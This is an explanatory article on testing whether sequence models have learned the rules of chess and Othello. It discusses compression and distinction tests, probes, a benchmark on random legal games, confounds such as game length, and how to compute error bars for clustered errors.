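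Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if it accepts exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence. But a model can be almost perfect on next-move tests and still be far from recovering the rules, as the random picker shows.

Their alternative builds on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite-state machines. Two move lists lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both, and to different states if some continuation is legal after only one. A tester can therefore check whether a model treats equal positions alike and distinguishes different ones without looking inside the network.

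### Two pairs of chess positions

The move lists e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 and g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5 put the same pieces on the same squares. In both, White is to move, all castling rights are intact and no en passant capture is possible, so the same 27 moves are legal. In the state that Walker and Lyons use, only one of the 75 labels differs, the one for the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, which can lead to a draw. That number is 2 after the first list and 0 after the second.

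A state model should therefore give the same answer for the other 74 labels. A next-move model should accept the same moves, but its probabilities may reasonably differ. People who open with g1f3 have different habits from people who open with e2e4, and a good imitator would reflect that. A fair test for equal treatment compares only which moves the model accepts.

The tester also has to define "equal". If both knights now return home with f3g1 c6b8, the resulting position repeats an earlier one in the first game but is new in the second, which matters for draws. Some programs also record an en passant square after every two-square pawn advance, even when no pawn can capture there, and would list one for the second order only. For a test of legal moves, it makes sense to match positions on the placement of the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights and any legal en passant capture.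 A program can find such pairs by replaying many games and grouping the move lists whose final positions agree on all four.

The positions in the second pair have identical boards but different castling rights. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1e2 g8f6, White has 28 legal moves, including castling with e1g1. If play continues e1f1 f8e7 f1e1 e7f8, the white king and a black bishop return to their starting squares, so every piece stands where it did before. But White can no longer castle because the king has moved. The other 27 moves are still legal.

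A model that missed the loss of castling rights would still get all 64 squares right, and 73 of the 75 labels if its counters were correct. Its top move would also be legal unless that move was castling, a popular choice in positions like this. Exact-state accuracy would reveal the error, as would comparing whether the model accepts e1g1 after each list.

The difference can also show up later. The continuation a2a3 a7a6 e1g1 is legal after the shorter list, but its third move is illegal after the longer one. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal after both lists the *interior*. The *boundary* consists of continuations that are legal after the first list but whose last move, and only that move, is illegal after the second.

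### The compression and distinction tests

The *compression* test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same state. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. They played 1,000 random legal games and picked a board that at least two of the games had passed through, which gave them two move lists for the same board.
2. They had the model generate 30 complete continuations after the first list, using only moves to which it gave a probability above a threshold ε of 0.01.
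3. They fed each continuation to the model after the second list and checked whether every move again had a probability above ε.
4. If any move in any of the 30 continuations failed, the pair scored 0. Otherwise it scored 1.

Compression precision is the average over many pairs. Testing 30 continuations gives an upper limit on the true score, because a longer search could only find more mismatches.

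The *distinction* test uses two move lists that lead to different states. The tester collects continuations that are legal after the first list and illegal after the second. Distinction recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after the first list and rejects after the second. The tester then collects continuations that the model accepts after the first list and rejects after the second. Distinction precision is the share of these that are in fact legal after the first list and illegal after the second.

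The compression and distinction tests are both necessary. The random picker in the column game accepts everything on every board, so it treats equal boards equally and gets a perfect compression score, but its distinction recall is zero because it never rejects anything.

Vafa and colleagues first applied the tests to taxi routes. They used the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides to build sequences of directions, such as "north" and "east", on a map with 4,580 intersections. The state is the current intersection plus the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third on random walks. They then tested the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and one on random legal games, called "synthetic".

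| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The taxi models were excellent by the usual standard. Nearly 100% of their top choices were valid turns, and 97% of the first model's routes were true shortest paths between points it had not been trained to connect. Yet that model passed the compression test for only a tenth of the states. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but treated half of the equal states as different. It scored 100% on compression when the test covered only one step, so its inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations.

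The contrast between the Othello models is even starker because they perform similarly on legality tests that use familiar games. The championship model's legality also collapsed when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves, so the low scores are unlikely to come from the metric alone.

A compression score of 0.00 may still reflect only small differences, because one mismatched move anywhere in 30 continuations fails a pair. If each continuation has 30 moves and the model's acceptance differs at each move with an independent probability of 1 in 200, only about 1% of pairs pass. The boards also came from random games, so the championship model was tested on move lists unlike its training data. The test therefore doesn't show how the model would treat two move orders that are both common in championship play.

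The 1% threshold may put human-trained models at a further disadvantage. A model of random play gives each legal move roughly equal probability, usually well above 1%, but a model of human play gives many legal moves a probability near 1%, so a slight difference between two move orders can push a move above or below the threshold. Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc and avoid it by testing only the move a model plays.

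Vafa and colleagues checked how much the threshold matters. For the random-walk taxi model, a smaller run with different values of ε gave these results:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold, the model accepts nearly everything and begins to resemble the random picker. No threshold made all three scores perfect, though 0.0001 came fairly close. The models trained on shortest routes did poorly on distinction at every threshold. The finding that random walks produced the most consistent model is therefore more reliable than any single score. Anyone who uses these tests should report results for several thresholds.

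### Board-state probes

A next-move model doesn't output a board, so researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activations to predict the contents of each square. Probe accuracy is not a reliable state-tracking score. In the taxi study, a probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time from the model trained on shortest routes, but that model failed nine in ten compression tests.

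Empty squares inflate the accuracy of chess probes. For a model trained on 500,000 random games, Balogh and Jelasity's probe was right on 84% of all squares, but on only 60% of the squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one.

A probe's accuracy may have little to do with the moves a model plays. Balogh and Jelasity trained some models to predict the next move and the board together. For the Lichess model, this raised the accuracy of the probe, a simple classifier that reads the board from the network, from 97.0% to practically 100%. The share of legal moves in test games did not improve, going from 99.85% to 99.83%.

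When an opponent tried to confuse the probe, 19% of the ordinary Lichess model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe reported, compared with 2% for the jointly trained model. (The paper's text describes this ratio the other way round, but only this reading fits its conclusion.) In most cases, then, the network contained enough information to rule out the illegal move it chose.

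A third piece of evidence is weaker. Balogh and Jelasity compared the changes to the final layer that would most improve move prediction with those that would most improve board prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles, which they take as a sign that the tasks use separate parts of the representation. But two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles. The network may also use the board in earlier layers, which a comparison at the final layer would miss.

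Li et al. and Nanda et al., who studied Othello models, argue that the boards their probes find do influence the models' moves. The results need not conflict, since the games, layers and ways of encoding the pieces differ. To establish influence in a particular model, a researcher has to change the encoded board and check whether the move changes.

Without such an experiment, a probe can still help sort errors. If an illegal move would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe, the model probably represents the position incorrectly. If the decoded board is correct and the move is illegal on it, the error more likely arises in how the network computes a move from the position.

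## Testing on random legal games: the chess state-tracking benchmark

Walker and Lyons tested their state models on 10,000 random legal games. Their largest models got every state right in at least about 99% of human games, but in at most 11% of the random ones.

### Generating random games

Walker and Lyons generated each random game as follows:

1. Start from the standard opening position.
2. List all legal moves, using python-chess, a free programming library.
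3. Pick one of them, each with equal probability, and play it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the game ends in checkmate or a draw. A draw that a player would normally have to claim, such as after a position occurs for the third time, also ends the game.
5. Keep the game if it lasted at least ten full moves, or 20 plies.

Each of these choices affects which positions the games reach. Games must begin from the standard position if the model reads only moves, because its input doesn't specify the starting position. White's 20 legal first moves are equally likely in a random game, so a2a3 is as common as e2e4. The first few positions still look fairly ordinary because most pieces are on their original squares.

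The list of legal moves must be complete, including every choice of promotion. When a pawn reaches the far side of the board, the player replaces it with a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and the list contains a separate move for each. People nearly always choose the queen, but random players choose another piece three times out of four. Random games are therefore likely to contain many boards where one player has three knights, or two bishops on squares of the same color. In the human games that Mészáros and colleagues used, only 0.43% of boards had such a pair of bishops or more pieces of one type than a player starts with.

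When every legal move is equally likely, pieces with more legal moves are more likely to move. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, White has 27 legal moves with 12 different pieces. Five of them belong to the bishop on f1 and one to the king, so the bishop moves with probability 5/27 (19%) and the king with probability 1/27 (4%). A program that first picked one of the 12 pieces at random and then a destination would move each with probability 1/12 (8%). Both methods are random, but the second is more than twice as likely to make White lose the right to castle on this turn.

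Choosing each legal move uniformly at random also doesn't sample games uniformly. A game's probability is one divided by the product of the number of legal moves at each turn, so games that offer the players few options come up more often than others of the same length. In *Statistics on random chess games*, Labelle corrects for this by weighting each game by that product. A tester could do the same, but a few games with very large weights might then dominate the score.

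The rule for ending games determines how much of the test consists of nearly empty boards. Labelle simulated 29.28 billion random games in which the players never claimed a draw. About 66.0% ended because too few pieces remained for checkmate, 15.5% ended in checkmate, 6.5% in stalemate and 12.0% under the automatic 75-move rule. Human games often end much earlier because someone resigns.

Walker and Lyons stop a game as soon as a player could claim a draw, which is possible after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Their games therefore contain less aimless play at the end. Some limit is necessary, because when Labelle removed the 75-move rule, about five games in a million reached a blocked position and were still going after 10,000 plies.

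The minimum length makes little difference to random games, since only about 0.06% of them end in checkmate within ten plies. A maximum length matters far more. Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 plies, and their random games average 97 plies, compared with 328 in the benchmark. Because they removed long games instead of truncating them, only games that ended within 150 plies remain. Checkmates probably make up a larger share of those, since random players take a long time to run out of pieces.

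A fixed seed, the number that initializes the random generator, lets other testers recreate the same games. A comment in PAWN's *random.rs*, part of a program that generates random chess games, describes the common mistake of giving the games in a batch consecutive seeds. Suppose a program generates 192 games from seed 42 by using seeds 42 through 233. A second batch from seed 43 would use seeds 43 through 234 and share 191 games with the first. A tester who treated the two batches as independent would greatly overestimate the evidence. PAWN avoids this by using the batch's seed to generate a random seed for each game.

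A program may produce different games from the same seed if a new version of its library lists the legal moves in a different order. Publishing the games themselves, as Walker and Lyons did, is safer.

### Other sources of unfamiliar games

Uniformly random play is only one way to depart from human habits, and the best choice depends on the claim under test.

| Source of the games | Claim it can test |
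|---|---|
| Uniformly random play | The model follows the rules even when the moves make no sense |
| Weak players | The model can handle poor but purposeful play |
| Human-like play with some random moves | The model tolerates a certain amount of unfamiliar play |
| Positions selected for one rule | The model applies that rule correctly |

Weak players are easy to obtain. Stockfish has adjustable skill levels that add noise to its search, and Mészáros and colleagues rate its lowest level at about 1350 to 1440. Another option is Maia, a set of nine models that imitate Lichess players rated from 1100 to 1900. But a model trained on Lichess games has seen plenty of weak play, so a high score against Maia would add little evidence that it has learned the rules.

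To mix random and human play, a program plays a random legal move with probability ε at each ply and otherwise copies human play. With ε = 5%, an 80-ply game contains four random moves on average, and 98% of games contain at least one. A tester can raise ε in steps to find where a model starts to fail. A sudden drop in performance at a small ε would be more worrying for practical use than a failure that appears only in completely random games.

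Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) vary familiarity differently in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, with 500 positions at each of three levels. The most familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate ones arise after 20 random plies from the start and do not occur in the database. For the least familiar, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. No sequence of legal moves leads to some of these positions, so a model has to be given the board instead of a list of moves.

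Random placement can also change how hard a position is, such as by putting the player to move in check. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, reads only the moves and was trained on 91 million human games. Its top move was legal in 99.9% of positions from random games, but in only 96.6% of those where the player was in check. A generator that produces more checks could therefore lower Allie's score even if the positions resembled its training games just as closely.

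Random play may rarely exercise special rules, so testing them requires specially selected positions. For example, a random player can castle only if it picks that move out of about 30 before it happens to move the king or the rook. A castling test could instead use pairs of positions like the one described earlier, with identical boards but different castling rights.

Mészáros and colleagues built several test sets of this kind for their model, which takes the board as input. They removed from the training data every board with extra pieces of one type or with two bishops on squares of the same color. The model's moves were legal on 97.2% of test boards with extra pieces and 97.6% of those with bishops on the same color, compared with 100% on familiar boards. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, the figure was 90.2%. Such tests can locate a weakness, but they don't measure how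 often it would lead to illegal moves in ordinary games.

The score also has to measure whether the model follows the rule. Allie predicted 70.4% of the en passant captures that people made, but this measures how well it imitates human players. A model could choose a different legal move in the remaining cases without breaking any rule.

### How the benchmark works

The models in Chess-World-Model learn from about ten million Lichess games to predict 75 labels that describe the state of the game at the start and after every ply. Each of the 64 squares has one label with 13 possible values, one for empty and twelve for the six piece types in two colors. One label gives the side to move, four give the castling rights and two give the en passant square. The two move counters take two labels each because the benchmark stores each counter as two bytes.

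For a game of T plies m₁ … m_T, the training loss is

L = −[1 / (75(T + 1))] × Σₜ Σⱼ log p(sₜ,ⱼ | m₁ … mₜ)

where sₜ,ⱼ is the correct value of label j after t plies. The loss is thus an average over all labels and all positions, including the starting one. The model predicts each label separately, so nothing in the output format rules out a board with two white kings.

Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), building each in four sizes. The one-layer models have 3.1 to 3.3 million parameters, the two-layer models 7.7 to 8.7 million, the four-layer models 16.9 to 21.0 million and the six-layer models 35.1 to 43.3 million.

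For each of the 16 combinations, they tried 108 training settings for one pass through the data, or 1,728 runs in total. They then retrained the best setting from scratch for four passes with two learning-rate schedules, and kept the model with the lower loss on the validation games. For the largest SLiCE, they used the second-best setting because the best one became unstable in the longer run.

All the training and validation games were played by humans, so random games had no influence on which models Walker and Lyons kept. At the largest size, the differences in validation loss that decided the selection were tiny. The transformer's two schedules, for example, gave losses of 0.00000747 and 0.00000764. Two models this close on human games could still differ considerably on random ones, and a developer who looked only at the validation loss would not notice.

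Each test has 10,000 games. Walker and Lyons pool the states from all the games in a test to calculate exact-state accuracy, so longer games count for more. The human test has 699,713 states and the random test has 3,290,303.

Walker and Lyons estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 10,000 games from each test set, with replacement, and recalculating the score. They drew whole games because errors within a game are related. The intervals are usually less than a percentage point wide, but they cover only the choice of test games, not how much the scores would change if someone trained the same model again from a different random start.

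### Scores on human and random games

The largest models did well on every measure of the human test and badly on both measures of the random one:

| Largest model | Exact-state accuracy, human | Exact-state accuracy, random | Whole-game accuracy, human | Whole-game accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 72.93% | 99.61% | 4.87% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 73.46% | 98.97% | 4.36% |
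| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 81.13% | 99.76% | 10.83% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 61.19% | 99.60% | 5.71% |

For every model, the share of wrong states was at least 500 times as high on random games as on human games. The transformer made at least one error in 39 of the 10,000 human games and in 9,513 of the random games.

The models rank differently on the two scores for random games. Gated DeltaNet has the lowest exact-state accuracy but the second-highest whole-game accuracy. This can happen when a model makes mistakes in slightly fewer games but stays wrong for longer once it makes one.

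As the models grew, their scores on human games converged, but their scores on random games continued to differ. Each cell in the next table gives exact-state accuracy on human games, then on random games. The last row gives the difference between the best and worst model in percentage points.

| Model | About 3 million parameters | About 8 million | About 18 million | About 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
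| Transformer | 26.69 / 2.63 | 74.44 / 8.58 | 99.86 / 59.45 | 99.96 / 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 41.23 / 4.14 | 96.57 / 33.16 | 99.85 / 70.85 | 99.95 / 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 51.97 / 5.66 | 98.13 / 33.31 | 99.94 / 68.78 | 99.99 / 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.47 / 5.05 | 99.12 / 36.15 | 99.93 / 56.88 | 99.96 / 61.19 |
| Best minus worst | 25.28 / 3.03 | 24.68 / 27.57 | 0.09 / 13.97 | 0.04 / 19.94 |

At 3 million parameters, all the models do so poorly on random games that the test on human games separates them better. At 8 million, both tests separate them. From 18 million on, the human test hardly separates them at all. Going from 18 million parameters to the largest size raises human scores by at most 0.1 points, but random scores by about 3 to 13 points. A developer who had only the human test might conclude that the larger models were a waste of computing power.

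Scores inevitably converge somewhat as they approach 100%, though small differences can still be meaningful. At the largest size, Mamba-3 makes the fewest errors on both human and random games. Otherwise, scores on human games are a poor predictor of how the models rank on random games. At 18 million parameters, SLiCE has the lowest score on human games and the highest on random games. At 40 million, the transformer and Gated DeltaNet tie on human games but are almost 12 points apart on random games.

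### The objection that nobody plays random chess

Scores on random games matter little for a chess site that tracks its users' games. Its users don't move at random, and the largest transformer already follows 99.6% of human games without an error. A small network also has limited capacity, so it may be sensible to use that capacity for positions that occur in practice, even if the model then scores worse on random games.

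Human experts provide the best support for this objection. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, chess experts recall the pieces in real game positions far better than novices do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces stand on random squares. Chess masters still know how the pieces move, but their memory depends on familiar patterns, and a model's might too.

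The objection is right about expected performance. A score of 73% on random games doesn't mean that a model will fail in 27% of the positions its users reach. It also doesn't predict performance against some other unusual opponent, whose games would lead to a different mix of positions.

But people also make the stronger claim that a model with a near-perfect score has learned the rules. Random games help test this claim because the rules apply equally to sensible and senseless moves. A program that applied the rules but made occasional random mistakes would make them equally often per ply in both kinds of game. If a model's error rate differs between human and random games, the model must be relying on something besides the rules, unless one kind of game is harder for some other reason.

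Uniform random play gives every legal move a positive probability, so it doesn't exclude the parts of the game that people avoid. Testers also don't choose which odd moves to include, so they can't tune the test to make a particular model look bad.

The comparison with experts is also less favorable to the models than it first appears. Recalling a static arrangement of pieces is a different task from following a game move by move. Campitelli and Gobet's *The mind's eye in blindfold chess* reviews experiments from 1991 in which the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma had games dictated to chess masters. The masters remembered the positions almost perfectly in both real games and games of random legal moves. Their memory dropped sharply only when the moves could be illegal.

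That result shows that someone reading the moves can follow random legal play well, but it doesn't prove that masters would pass the benchmark. Campitelli and Gobet note that masters still recalled real games somewhat better. They explain the good results on random legal games by saying that such games drift only slowly into positions without familiar patterns. If so, masters might also lose track in a random game lasting hundreds of plies.

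The models had to follow random games averaging about 328 plies, compared with about 69 for the human games. Having more chances to make a mistake explains little of the difference in scores by itself. A model that got 99.6% of 69-ply games entirely right would still get about 98% of 328-ply games entirely right if its error rate per ply stayed the same. But the error rate may rise in games longer than most of those in training, and a mistake that persists makes more states wrong in a long game. If a model misplaces a piece at ply 60 and never corrects it, the last 10 states of a 69-ply game are wrong, compared with the last 269 of a 328-ply game. Scores are much higher on *length-matched random games*, which Walker and Lyons cut to the lengths of the human test games. The contrast between human games and the original random games therefore isn't enough to show that the models failed to learn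 the rules.

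## Ruling out other explanations for the gap

When the random games are at most as long as human ones, the largest models get between 96.60% and 99.03% of states right. Most of the original gap disappears, but the models still make far more errors than on human games. Before attributing the remaining gap to unfamiliar play, a tester has to rule out other causes, such as moves missing from the training data, human test positions that also appear in that data, labels that are hard for reasons unrelated to the board, and chance. Walker and Lyons report checks for several of these in their appendices.

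### Moves missing from the training data

A model can't learn what a move token means if the token never occurs in training. The state models read each move as one token that combines the starting square, the destination and any promotion. This gives 64 × 64 × 5 = 20,480 combinations, most of them impossible, such as a move from a1 to b8. Walker and Lyons found the same 1,968 distinct tokens in the training games and the random test games. Ruoss and colleagues give 1,968 as the number of possible moves in this notation, so both collections contain every possible move.

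This rules out unseen tokens but not rare ones. Of the 1,968 tokens, 132 are promotions to a rook, bishop or knight, which are far more common in random games than in human ones. A model may have trained on few examples of some of them. A tester could check whether this matters by separately scoring the random games that contain no such promotions.

### Human test positions copied from training

The gap could also arise because the models recall positions from the training games, which would inflate their score on human games. Walker and Lyons compared both tests with all 9.95 million training games, which contain 680 million positions. They looked for identical move lists from the start of the game, and for identical positions regardless of the moves that led there.

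| What also occurs in training | Human test | Original random test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete games | 5 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 |
| Move lists up to some ply | 17.24% | 1.22% |
| Positions, ignoring the move counters | 22.52% | 2.33% |

When a move list occurs in training, all its shorter beginnings do too, so the counts also show how soon a game departs from every training game. The human test has about 12 matching lists per game, including the empty list at the start, so the average human game follows some training game for about 11 plies. The average random game does so for only three.

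Copying explains almost none of the models' score on human games. The largest models got 99.93% to 99.98% of states right on the 579,109 human test positions with new move lists, and scored in the same range on the 542,148 positions that were themselves new. Excluding either repeated move lists or repeated positions lowers the transformer's accuracy only from 99.96% to 99.95%.

Walker and Lyons point out that the models may still rely on patterns common to human games. A new position from a human game usually resembles many training positions, and removing exact copies doesn't change that.

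### Game length

The random games average 328 plies and the human games 69, and there is good reason to expect models to do worse on longer input even if the kind of play stays the same. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, and measured how many training examples each network needed. With division by 5 and sequences of up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed 2 million examples when it had to give the running total after each number, which is how the chess models report the state. It needed only 1,700 when it could write out the totals after reading the whole sequence.

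Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that transformers learn largely separate solutions for different lengths. Training on examples of one length hardly helps with another and can even hurt. A transformer trained on games that average under 70 plies may therefore be unable to reliably work out the board position at ply 300, whoever is playing.

Recurrent networks reuse more of what they learn across sequence lengths, but they can also fail on long input. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) suggests that training on short sequences exposes a network to only some of the stored states it reaches on longer ones. In the experiments, 100 more training steps with varied initial states were enough for the networks to handle sequences of 32,000 tokens.

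In an artificial task, a researcher can change the length and keep everything else the same. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) uses five items, each with its own state, and a list of swaps between them. The models train on lists of 2–10 swaps and are tested on new lists of 2–10, 11–19, 20–40 and 40–80 swaps. Length is harder to isolate in human chess because a 300-ply human game is also an unusual kind of game, so it is easier to shorten the random games instead.

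Walker and Lyons made their length-matched games as follows:

1. List the lengths of the 10,000 human test games, from longest to shortest.
2. For each length L, take the shortest unused random game that lasted at least L plies.
3. Keep its first L plies and discard the rest.

For example, suppose the human games last 90, 40 and 20 plies and the random games last 300, 95 and 50. The procedure cuts the 95-ply game to 90, the 50-ply game to 40 and the 300-ply game to 20. It uses every random game exactly once. The matched set has 699,713 positions, the same as the human test, and the two sets have the same number of positions as each other at each ply.

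The matching procedure introduces some selection. A random game can replace a 90-ply human game only if it lasted at least that long, so short random games can only be matched to short human games. Human games also run to their actual end, whereas most of the matched random games stop in the middle of play and so contain fewer final positions. The effect on the score is probably small, because random games usually last much longer than human ones and few are too short to match most human games. The matched games are also the opening parts of the original random games, so the two random scores are not independent. A tester could check both points by generating new random games and matching them differently.

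In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Walker and Lyons reported only the human test and the original random test. They added the length-matched games in a revision, probably in or after late July, since the seed for the matching, 20260724, looks like a date. Quoting only the first version makes the effect of unfamiliar play look much larger than the later results support.

| Largest model | Exact-state accuracy, human | Exact-state accuracy, length-matched random | Error rate, random ÷ human |
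|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | about 65 |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | about 70 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | about 100 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | about 30 |

The transformer's error rate is 0.04% on human games, 2.62% on length-matched random games and 27.07% on the original random games. Matching the lengths removes about 90% of the gap between its error rates on human and random games, and between 87% and 97% of the gap for the other models. The ratios in the last column are rough because the human error rates are so small, especially for Mamba-3.

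The part of the gap that disappears when the random games are cut short may not be due to length alone. Late positions in a random game are also stranger than early ones, because the players have had more time to promote pawns to extra knights or wander with their kings. Cutting the games removes much of this strangeness along with the length. The remaining gap shows how much the kind of play matters at ordinary lengths, but not how much it matters later in a game.

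Matching also changes the ranking of the models. Gated DeltaNet has the lowest score on the original random games but the second-highest on the matched ones, while SLiCE drops from second place to last. The original random test would have misled a developer choosing a model for games of ordinary length.

### Move counters and the stage at which errors begin

Exact-state accuracy also depends on the two move counters. The full-move number rises by one after each Black move, and the half-move clock counts plies since the last capture or pawn move.

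Walker and Lyons scored the parts of the state separately on the original random games:

| Part of the state | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 81.25% | 84.97% | 92.08% | 87.44% |
| Side to move, castling and en passant | 97.53% | 98.34% | 99.26% | 99.93% |
| Everything except counters | 81.10% | 84.64% | 92.01% | 87.43% |
| Both counters | 84.85% | 84.77% | 86.99% | 65.92% |
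| Complete state | 72.93% | 73.46% | 81.13% | 61.19% |

Gated DeltaNet gets only the counters wrong in about a quarter of all states (87.43% minus 61.19%). Counting doesn't explain the remaining errors, because the models still get the board wrong in 8% to 19% of states.

A model can get the high scores for castling and en passant without following the game closely. Late in a random game, both players have usually lost the right to castle and an en passant capture is seldom possible, so the correct labels hardly change.

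The scores by stage show where the errors begin. They give exact-state accuracy on the original random games for selected stretches of 20 plies:

| Plies | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99% | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| 80–100 | 89.75% | 86.50% | 96.01% | 95.07% |
| 160–180 | 79.95% | 80.17% | 88.99% | 86.80% |
| 240–260 | 72.82% | 82.01% | 88.26% | 13.23% |
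| 320–340 | 37.61% | 34.53% | 46.44% | 1.25% |
| 400–420 | 0.04% | 14.34% | 20.74% | 0.00% |
| 500–520 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Between plies 80 and 100, the models already get 4% to 13.5% of states wrong. Many human games last that long, and the full-move number is only 41 to 51, so both the length and the counter value are familiar. This supports the result from the matched games.

Most of these early errors are small. At plies 80 to 100, the transformer gets 10.25% of states wrong but only 0.15% of labels, or about 1.1 wrong labels per wrong state. If it had missed an ordinary move entirely, at least two squares would be wrong. A single wrong label could mean that it mistook one piece for another or that the half-move clock is off. Tracking the clock requires some knowledge of the board, because the notation doesn't mark captures and a model has to know whether the destination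 square was occupied.

Gated DeltaNet fails much more abruptly, falling from 86.80% at plies 160–180 to 13.23% at plies 240–260. It still gets 98.60% of labels right in the later range, again about one wrong label per state. This fits a failure to count, since the full-move number is then between 121 and 131, and few human games last long enough to include such values.

A further problem may arise at ply 510. Two bytes store the full-move number, and the high byte is 0 until the number passes 255. After ply 510 the number is 256, so the high byte has to become 1 and the low byte has to return to 0. Human games of that length are so rare that the training data may hardly contain a 1 in the high byte. A model that always predicts 0 there would get every later state wrong, even if it predicted the board perfectly.

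This explanation is inferred from how the benchmark stores the number, and it can't account for the earlier failures. No model gets any of the last stretch in the table right, even though half of it comes before ply 510. The transformer is already almost always wrong a hundred plies earlier. Full-move numbers above 200 are probably too rare in training for the models to learn them well, regardless of what happens to the high byte.

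The set of games also changes from row to row, because short games drop out as the ply number rises. That may be why SLiCE appears to improve slightly between plies 160–180 and plies 240–260.

### Errors that come in runs

If the transformer had an independent 2.62% chance of an error at each position in a matched game, it would get through 70 positions without an error in about 16% of games (0.9738⁷⁰). It actually does so in 76.62% of them.

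| Largest model | Games without an error, if errors were independent | Games without an error, observed | Wrong positions per game with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16% | 76.62% | 7.8 |
| SLiCE | 9% | 73.59% | 9.0 |
| Mamba-3 | 51% | 89.38% | 6.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 40% | 82.07% | 5.0 |

The figures for independent errors are calculated for games of 70 positions each. Allowing for different lengths raises them somewhat, because short games have fewer positions where an error can occur. If half the games had 40 positions and half had 100, the transformer's figure would be 21% instead of 16%, still far below the observed share.

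The errors therefore cluster in a minority of games. One likely reason is that mistakes persist. If a model confuses a knight with a bishop, its label for that square stays wrong until the piece moves or is captured. A recurrent network can carry the mistake forward in its stored state. A transformer works out the position again from the whole move list at each ply, but the moves that confused it are still in the list, so it may make the same mistake again. Some games may also contain more difficult positions. A tester could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the same label stays wrong from one ply to the next.

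The gap between human and random games arises almost entirely because errors start more often in random play, and hardly at all because they last longer. The transformer makes an error in 39 of the 10,000 human games and in 2,338 of the matched random ones, 60 times as many. But a human game with an error has about seven wrong positions, close to the 7.8 in a random game with an error. Testers should therefore report the share of games with an error and the ply of the first error, alongside the average over positions.

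### How much the scores could vary by chance

Because errors cluster, the 700,000 positions contain much less information than 700,000 independent positions would. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.04 percentage points around the transformer's 97.38%. Walker and Lyons resampled whole games 10,000 times and obtained an interval from 97.22% to 97.54%, or ±0.16 points. Roughly 40,000 independent positions would give an interval of that width.

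Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions often concern one passage of text. Let s be the score on a question or position, s̄ the average of all n scores, and SE the standard error that assumes independence. The corrected standard error is

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j from the same group. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of these products are positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the corrected error was 3.05 times as large as the simple one. For chess, each game is a group. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such calculations.

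Two models tested on the same games tend to do worse on the same ones, so Miller recommends calculating the difference in score on each item first, then the uncertainty of the average difference. For example, two versions of Gated DeltaNet score 98.71% (interval 98.61% to 98.81%) and 98.87% (interval 98.76% to 98.96%) on the matched games. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.06 to 0.25 points and excludes zero.

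A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This approximation is known as the rule of three and comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 5% for p. After 10,000 games without an error, the limit is about 0.03% of games.

The rule has to be applied to games rather than positions, because positions from the same game are not independent. Treating the 700,000 positions as independent would put the limit at 0.0004% of positions. But if 0.03% of games each had eight wrong positions, about 0.0034% of positions would be wrong, eight times that limit.

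None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. Each score that Walker and Lyons report comes from a single trained network, and another run of the same design could get a score far outside the interval.

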